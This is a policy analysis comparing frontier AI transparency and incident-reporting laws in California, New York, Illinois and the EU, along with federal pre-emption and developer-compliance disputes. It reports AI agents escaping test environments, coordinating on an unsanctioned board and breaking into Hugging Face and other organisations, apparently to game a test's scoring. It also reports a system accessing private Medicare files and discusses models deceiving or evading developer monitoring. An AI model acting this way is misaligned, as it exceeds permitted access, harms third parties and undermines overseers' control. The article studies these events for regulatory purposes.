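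Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Much of the act repeats California's text word for word, including the subjects a framework must cover and the redaction rule. But it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable. Researchers could then compare many reports by computer, although the law doesn't set common tests or units.

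Illinois also requires a yearly disclosure statement with the company's names, offices and owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who holds a stake of at least 5 per cent or held one in the previous five years. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current statement. This is a registration requirement, and the developer doesn't need the state's approval for a particular model. The statement helps officials identify who is responsible for a model and whose revenue counts towards the threshold.

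Lawyers disagree about when the Illinois duties on transparency reports and incident reports begin. A 2026 summary in the National Law Review dates both from January 2028. The statute, however, sets that date for the framework and the audit, and gives no date for the reports later than the law's general start in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists only the framework and audit as starting in 2028. On this reading, a large developer would have to summarise assessments made under its framework a year before Illinois required it to have one. Developers that already publish frameworks in California can avoid this problem by using those.

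Davis Wright Tremaine also argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers offer the same models throughout the country. This seems right for public documents, because people in any state can read a framework posted in California. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write one fixed safety test into law, but a weaker reason to let each company decide which modifications it must report. The states have copied that feature along with the rest.

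### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act would have covered the company in the example from its first release, when its model's training had taken nearly ten times that amount.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will do so. The Commission may therefore learn about a model before training ends. The Commission also keeps a public list of models with systemic risk.

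The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation on each model's design, training and testing. On request, they provide it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Companies that build products on the model receive a separate set of documents. The public gets a summary of the training content, which matters more for copyright than for weapons risks.

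Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. The code of practice on general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they are doing so. Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Developers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way.

A signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with systemic risk and submits it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the European market. The signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version. The report must justify the decision to release the model and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

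Officials can use those samples to check a developer's claims. If a developer reports that its model refused nearly all requests for help with nerve agents, but an official finds useful instructions in two of five randomly chosen answers, the official has good reason to doubt the claim and can ask for more samples. Readers of a Californian summary might see only the refusal rate.

Signatories must update the report when they have reason to think that their justification has been undermined. For their most capable models, they must generally do so at least every six months. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive commercial information.

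Most of these duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus around safety frameworks in state and international rules. The rules differ more on who should read the frameworks than on what developers should write in them. In California, the public gets a summary, and the state has no routine right to the full text. In the EU, a regulator gets the full text, and the public may get nothing beyond the training summary. The EU's arrangement is better for testing a particular claim, but California's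 is more useful to outside researchers, who may notice problems that a busy regulator has missed.

The table sets out when each report is due and who can read it. The Illinois dates follow the wording of the statute.

| Report | When it is due | Who can read it | Where, and from when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Reviewed yearly; changes published within 30 days | Public, with redactions | California 2026; New York 2027; Illinois 2028 |
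| Transparency report | At each release of a new or substantially modified model | Public, with redactions | California 2026; New York and Illinois 2027 |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | State officials | California 2026; New York and Illinois 2027 |
| Critical safety incident report | After an incident: 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | State officials | California 2026; New York and Illinois 2027 |
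| Disclosure statement on ownership | At regular intervals and after changes | State officials | New York and Illinois 2027 |
| Independent audit report | Yearly | Public, with redactions | Illinois 2028 |
| EU notification | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold | European Commission, which lists the models publicly | EU 2025 |
| EU technical documentation | Kept up to date and supplied on request | AI Office | EU 2025 |
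| Summary of training content | At release, then updated | Public | EU 2025 |
| Safety and Security Model Report | At release, and generally every six months for the most capable models | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Signatories of the EU code |

### Voluntary and abandoned schemes

In 2023 the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large advanced economies, agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers as part of its Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, launched a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident handling, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round.

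These reports are easier to compare than frameworks that each company organises in its own way, because every company answers the same questions. But the OECD doesn't verify the answers, and a company can stop answering without breaking a law. The questions are also mainly about a company's general practices, so the answers can't replace a report on a particular model.

The United States came close to a mandatory federal scheme in 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had called for reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the states later adopted, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also collects American chemical declarations, proposed a rule to carry out the order. Companies would have reported every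 quarter on training runs above the threshold and on very large computing clusters, including any planned for the next six months. They would then have answered the bureau's questions on matters such as security and safety test results.

Like some of the bureau's chemical declarations, these reports would have covered planned activity, so officials would have known about a large training run before it began. The states' transparency reports arrive only at release, when the developer has already spent the money and wants to sell the product. But the federal reports would have been confidential, so the public would have learned little from them. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the bureau never issued a final rule.

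His administration has since preferred voluntary arrangements. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes a later executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", as adopting a voluntary safety standard similar to the states' approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord isn't legally enforceable, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it morally binding.

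### Federal law and pre-emption

Congress could pre-empt, or override, the state laws by passing a federal statute. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. As of early December 2026, Congress hadn't passed such a statute, and the state laws remained in place.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving certain federal broadband funds.

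An executive order doesn't repeal a state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the authority to repeal one. In July 2026, the commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the past year's main attempts to override state laws was a statute.

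Federal pressure can still stop a state from passing a law. In February 2026, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill with the same computing threshold as California's. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

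According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI proposed a different route in June 2026, in which Congress would write the main state requirements into federal law and then pre-empt the states. Developers would have one set of rules, but states couldn't add to them if they proved too weak. Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined transparency duties like California's with a three-year pre-emption of some state laws on AI development. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against the pre-emption.

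In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require risk-management frameworks, model documentation, independent audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The word "new" could mean that existing state laws would stand, but courts might have to decide.

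On 19 November 2026, Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a revised version with "floor pre-emption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month, so the revised approach has better prospects in the Congress that opens in January 2027, but its supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

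A federal floor would settle some differences easily. If Congress required incident reports within 24 hours, that deadline would replace California's weaker usual limit of 15 days. The comparison would be harder if a federal law required a detailed report for regulators alone, because California requires a shorter one that anybody can read. Someone would have to decide which requirement is more protective, and that decision would determine whether the public kept its access.

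## Reporting AI incidents and the internal use of models

A developer publishes its transparency report when it releases a model, so the report can't cover later accidents or models that the company uses only internally. California, New York and Illinois therefore also require developers to report critical safety incidents and to summarise the risks of internal use. Both kinds of report go to state officials in confidence.

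LawAI, a legal research group, argues that mandatory incident reports help close the gap between what companies and governments know about AI. Companies might otherwise be reluctant to disclose serious events, and real incidents can help settle disagreements about the risks. How much officials learn depends on what the law counts as an incident.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of event, any one of which counts as a critical safety incident. The table follows the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act.

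| Event | What must happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Someone accesses, modifies or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, materialises | Harm resulting from that risk |
| Loss of control | The model is no longer under control | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

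A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Theft of the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to an injury, though a single injury is enough. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model in the world and nobody was hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

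The wording on catastrophic harm is less clear. The natural reading requires actual harm on the scale in the act's definition of catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths. A broader reading would include smaller harm from the same danger, such as three deaths in a failed attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to design.

Deception by a model is the only event that a developer may have to report before anyone is harmed, but the definition is narrow. The model must deceive its own developer, not just a customer. The definition also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so researchers can run these tests without filing a report each time the model deceives them. The developer must also judge whether the behaviour demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk.

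A reportable incident can involve a model that isn't on the market. California's reporting form must ask for the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes a portal through which members of the public can also file reports. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

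### Deadlines

New York and Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word but shortened the deadline. The table also gives the deadlines in the EU's code of practice.

| Place | Usual deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident | Cal OES |
| New York | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that one did | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
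| Illinois | 72 hours | When the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| EU code | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | When the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement | AI Office |

When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how many days it lasts. Suppose all three state laws are in force and a company finds strong evidence of an incident on 3 March, then confirms it on 12 March. In Illinois, the report would be due by 6 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 12 March, which would give it until 27 March. The version published by the New York State Senate (2026) mentions both a determination and a reasonable belief, but the reasonable-belief test would have little effect if a company could always wait for a determination.

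In all three states, if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, this rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose a developer loses control of a model in a hospital's computer system, and patients are in danger. Because the loss of control hasn't yet injured anyone, the 24-hour deadline may not apply unless the model has also deceived its developer. A developer would be reckless to rely on that reading, but a clearer law would cover the danger even before anyone is hurt.

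The EU's Code of Practice covers a wider range of harm, including serious harm to health, property or the environment and violations of fundamental rights. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure that their model caused or is reasonably suspected of causing, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They have five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. They must update their reports and keep them for at least five years, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

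These deadlines are for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Freshfields. In November 2025, the European Commission published a template for reporting incidents involving general-purpose models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A common template should make firms' reports easier to compare.

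### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, which are models that can carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. KQED reports that the agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released.

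Press accounts said the attack was meant to steal the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Motive is not part of the state definition, so whether the attack meets it doesn't depend on which account is right.

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident. It disclosed this publicly within days and worked with Hugging Face on a fuller account. If California's 15-day deadline had applied from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report to the state.

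At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. That seems right for three of the four events, on the known facts. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there are no reports of death, injury, or damage approaching a billion dollars.

Deception is harder to rule out. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, so using an unsanctioned message board arguably subverted OpenAI's controls. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to test hacking, not to elicit deception of OpenAI. And an attack on a real company by hundreds of agents could be evidence of increased catastrophic risk. But escaping through a security flaw isn't necessarily deceptive. Whether the agents were deceptive depends on whether they also misled OpenAI's staff or disguised their activity from its monitoring.

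LawAI calls the answer "far from clear" under all three state laws. Snow's statement shows how the agency that receives the reports interprets the law, but it doesn't bind a court. The New York and Illinois laws would have left the same doubt, because their shorter deadlines apply to the same list of events.

The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack much better because it requires neither an injury nor deception. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't list such breaches separately, so a company that hasn't signed the code could dispute whether it had to report one.

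The public learned of the attack faster than SB 53 would have required OpenAI to tell the state. But Hugging Face had already announced the breach, so OpenAI would have found it difficult to stay silent. A developer could stay silent much more easily if its model broke into a company that didn't notice.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's systems accessed non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to Australia on 10 September.

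The Californian definition doesn't appear to cover this event. A loss of privacy isn't a death or bodily injury. SB 53 includes intangible property, so damage to data might count as property damage, but the total would have to exceed a billion dollars. Opening files on another organisation's portal doesn't in itself deceive the developer. The deception test could matter only if the systems had hidden their activity from OpenAI's monitoring, and the delay before OpenAI found out doesn't show that they hid it.

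Under a different definition, a 15-day or 72-hour deadline could have applied to OpenAI's report of 10 September. The report would have met the 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August. It would have missed the 72-hour deadline even if OpenAI had found out on 31 August. But both deadlines start when the developer finds out, so neither would have shortened the weeks between the access and its discovery.

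The state laws' incident-reporting duties also wouldn't have ensured that Australia heard about it. Developers send routine reports to state officials, who may pass them to certain other authorities. The laws don't require the developer to notify the organisation whose files its model opened.

### OpenAI's request to widen SB 53

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that might get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which also includes stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

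The Hugging Face attack would probably meet this description. It was unclear in July whether the agents had taken any customer data, but the proposal covers conduct that *could* compromise confidential information. The proposal might also cover the access to the Medicare portal if the systems were being trained or evaluated and got past a security control.

Monitoring would help developers discover these events sooner, which a reporting deadline can't do. But the quoted proposal calls for monitoring without explicitly requiring developers to tell the state what they find. To require that, the legislature would also have to add such conduct to the definition of a critical safety incident.

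OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, since a wider law would impose the same costs on its competitors, but the case for the change doesn't depend on its motives. In July, Anthropic said that its Claude models had also left their test environments and got into the systems of three outside organisations. Two leading developers had therefore disclosed the same kind of failure within a month, and the law didn't clearly require either to report it.

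### Summaries of risk from internal use

A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It must do this every three months unless it gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to any different schedule.

Officials can use the summaries to learn about a powerful model that the company uses for its own research but hasn't released. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

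SB 53 doesn't prescribe what a summary should contain. The summary requirement covers "any assessment", so a developer that has assessed nothing in a quarter may have nothing to send, although its framework has to cover these risks. The act doesn't define "internal use" either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and a developer might argue that testing a model isn't using it.

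In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) try to fill in the missing content. They focus on models that do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the systems that run other models. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, could sabotage safety research or plant flaws in its successor's training data. The paper also covers internally used models that are available to customers, because releasing a model doesn't make its work inside the company any safer.

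The proposal sorts the questions into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. If a company can't answer them all, Charnock and colleagues would give priority to these:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models
- which safety measures apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and by what method

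They chose these because they expect them to be very informative without burdening companies much. The last is especially useful to an official because it is a number. If a developer reported that experts had reviewed 90 per cent of changes in one quarter and 40 per cent in the next, the official would know to ask about the drop. A statement that the company applies "appropriate human oversight" could stay the same in both quarters.

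Publishing some answers could do harm. Details of a monitoring system might help an attacker evade it, and news of a sudden shift of computing power to internal research might lead competitors to speed up their own. The paper therefore recommends a general public report and a fuller private one for regulators or trusted evaluators. It suggests separate periodic reports rather than a section in each model's system card, because internal work continues between releases. A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly.

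The main weakness is that outsiders can't easily check the answers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but think developers have little incentive to mislead, partly because a written record could expose them later. That seems optimistic, because a false answer is likely to come out only if an employee, an evaluator or an accident reveals what happened inside the company. A company under commercial pressure may accept that risk.

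Access by outside researchers provides better evidence. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR later gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk report on all four. But the companies granted that access voluntarily, and SB 53 doesn't require it.

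### How pathogen laboratories report accidents

US laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins have to report much smaller failures. They register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run. A laboratory must notify the program immediately when it discovers a theft, loss or release, then send a form within seven days.

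A release includes a worker's possible exposure to an agent as well as the agent's escape from containment equipment. If a researcher tears a glove while handling anthrax, the laboratory may have to report a release even if the researcher stays healthy. The duty to report depends on a failure of containment, while SB 53 counts a loss of control only after someone has been hurt. A similar rule for AI developers would require them to report any model that got out of its test environment, and it would clearly cover the Hugging Face attack.

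The program publishes yearly totals without naming the laboratories. They have typically shown more than a hundred releases, far fewer losses and almost no thefts. Many of the reported losses turn out to be inventory errors.

A high number of incident reports can be a good sign. Suppose two laboratories each have 50 small releases in a year. One trains its staff to report every torn glove and files 45 reports, while the other files five. The first laboratory's managers know about most of their problems and can fix them, even though its count makes it look nine times as dangerous. To tell better reporting from worse safety, an analyst needs to count events that are harder to miss, such as infections among staff. If reports of minor releases double while infections stay the same, staff have probably become more willing to report.

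Firms are also more likely to report incidents if they can do so without admitting fault. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious AI incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the law firm doubts that this will always hold in practice.

### California's yearly summary

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) expects the office to publish these reports, but the statute only requires the office to send them to the legislature and the governor. California's Attorney General must produce a similar report on disclosures by employees. New York's first incident summary is due from 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029, and both must also include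 recommendations for any changes needed to the law.

If Cal OES keeps its reading of the definition, the Hugging Face attack won't be in the first summary. The office could then report a total of zero for a year in which two developers admitted that their models had broken into other organisations. That total would mean only that no event the office reviewed met a narrow test.

Anonymous totals work for pathogens because there are hundreds of registered laboratories, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. If the summary gives a total of four incidents, one company could have had all four or four companies could have had one each, and the legislature would need to respond differently in each case. The total also wouldn't show whether a company that reported nothing had no incidents or missed them because of poor monitoring.

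Breaking the total down would help, but it would weaken anonymity. If the summary listed one loss of control that caused an injury, anyone who had read the news might know which company was responsible. If only two companies had reported, each could work out the other's incidents, as exporters can with a table of licences. Statistical offices often require at least three contributors to each published figure, and that rule would allow only one category in a year with four incidents.

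Adding the incident totals from California, New York and Illinois won't give a national figure, because a company may have to report the same incident in all three states. Without names or dates, a reader couldn't tell that the three entries describe a single event.

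## Judging whether an AI developer has complied

Anyone judging whether a developer has complied has to ask whether it published complete documents on time, whether those documents are true, and whether it did what it promised. Each question depends on different evidence, so a developer can pass on one and fail on another. A count of incidents can't show whether a developer kept to the rules.

| Question | Evidence | Who can obtain it |
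|---|---|---|
| Were the documents complete and on time? | Dated copies, release dates and the statute's list of required contents | Anyone, for public documents; state officials, for incident reports and summaries of internal risk |
| Are they true? | Test logs, sample outputs, records of computing use | The developer, and auditors or investigators with access; outsiders can repeat some tests on a public model |
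| Did the developer do what it promised? | Internal decisions, reviews of safeguards, monitoring records | The developer and its employees, and auditors or investigators with access |

It can be hard to judge even whether a developer published a document on time. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives an example from Google. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that made the accusations, so this is one side's account. In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the group that the older model's evaluations applied, then added that Google had run more before launch. A week later Google released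 Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project infers that the updated mode had already been running on the new model. If so, the public assessment came a week late, but only Google knows which model the mode was using.

A commitment is easier to check if it includes a number. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on one honesty test. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, so the release couldn't have violated it, but outsiders could compare the two figures without help from xAI.

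### A yardstick that the developer writes

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow a framework that it wrote itself and can rewrite. Some developers also make separate, voluntary promises. Anthropic's best-known safety document is its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company originally promised to pause development if a model became dangerous before adequate safeguards were ready. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them.

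In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the pause commitment. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Because the commitment was in a voluntary document, dropping it probably didn't count as a change to the framework that the law requires, so the law had little bearing on the decision.

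Anthropic had reasons for the change. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. But a rule that stops a company's business as soon as its own staff report a danger gives them a motive not to report it. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were advancing quickly. A pause by a careful developer may do little for safety if a careless one keeps going.

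Another, more general argument for allowing revisions is that developers wrote their first frameworks before they knew what later models could do, and some of the tests they relied on are no longer informative. If the law barred developers from changing any promise, they would also make vaguer ones.

The objection is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. If the company can withdraw the promise at that point, employees, customers and legislators shouldn't have relied on it. The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Each company that relaxes its rules also gives the others a reason to do the same.

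A revision is easier to defend if the developer published the conditions for it in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Outsiders could at least check whether it had announced the change. Anthropic's pause commitment had no comparable public conditions for its removal, though the company publicly announced the new version.

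Revising a framework isn't a breach in itself. An assessor should judge conduct by the version in force when it occurred and record later changes separately. Otherwise, a developer that broke a promise in February could weaken it in March and appear to have complied.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, on 5 February 2026. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by leaving out safeguards its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

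A clause in a table in the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" when a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer, for instance by sabotaging research. According to a neighbouring column, a model that can get past OpenAI's controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage every other danger. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

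The clause applies to use inside the company. For public release, the same table requires safeguards against misuse by customers, and OpenAI described its safeguards at length. Any breach would therefore have begun when OpenAI's staff started using the model on a large scale, possibly before the release.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) supplies most of the facts. The model passed the company's thresholds on all three hacking evaluations. On one, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, while its predecessor completed eight. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached the High level, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out.

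OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but the system analysed activity afterwards and couldn't stop a harmful action in progress. The company acknowledged that this wouldn't be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. It then wrote that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy.

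Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The column of requirements contains no condition about autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 commentary by an outside writer with no stake in the later dispute, had already noted that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. It mentioned no second condition.

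OpenAI's reading has some support, but another part of the framework undermines it. The phrase about autonomy is in the same row of the table and describes the danger that misalignment safeguards address, since a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to sabotage anything. But elsewhere the framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that low autonomy is one way to meet the requirement, with the evidence set out in a safeguards report, rather than a reason to skip the report.

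The evidence about the model's autonomy is mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. However, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it find new results after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested better "long-horizon autonomy", but concluded that the model fell short of the capability in the framework. It also admitted that it had no robust way to measure that capability and relied on substitute tests. OpenAI thus treated uncertainty about hacking ability, but not about autonomy, as a reason for caution.

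A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it complied with SB 53 and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the judgement on autonomy. The California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

A finding of violation would require all four of the following to be true.

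| Condition | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| The *Preparedness Framework* was part of OpenAI's legal framework in February 2026 | Unclear |
| OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale | Likely, but the framework doesn't define "large-scale" |
| The clause applied regardless of autonomy | The better reading of the text, though OpenAI disputes it |
| OpenAI lacked the required safeguards | Largely conceded in the system card |

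OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says it is the company's framework under SB 53. It divides cyber risk into three tiers but doesn't specify a safeguard for each. It isn't clear whether this document was in force when OpenAI released the model. If it was, OpenAI could argue that the disputed clause was never legally binding. A prosecutor could answer that the newer document describes the two frameworks as *together* setting out OpenAI's practices.

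On the State Department's scale for treaties, the public record supports a compliance concern, but not a violation. The case is stronger if OpenAI is judged against its voluntary promise, because the first condition then no longer matters. OpenAI and other major developers pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to follow their frameworks. An assessor could reasonably find non-adherence to that pledge, although an adherence concern would be the safer grade while the scale of internal use is unknown. OpenAI's internal drafts from 2025 could show what the clause's writers meant by it, and records from early 2026 could show when anyone first noticed the ambiguity.

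OpenAI does fairly well on the other two questions. It published the system card on the day of release, and nobody has shown that its account of the safeguards was false. Critics could make their case only because OpenAI had disclosed the weakness of its monitoring, so a company that disclosed less would have been harder to accuse.

Another dispute about the same framework followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the internal model involved seemed to have reached "Critical", the level above High. At that level, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models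 Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI first placed a model at Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. That designation doesn't settle whether the earlier model had reached Critical in July.

### Scores for openness and safety

Two independent projects score AI developers, and readers sometimes mistake a low score for a finding of non-compliance.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose. Its researchers give each company a point for every indicator it satisfies, out of 100 on subjects such as training data, computing power and how people use a model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The fall partly reflects harder indicators and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so it overstates how much any one company changed.

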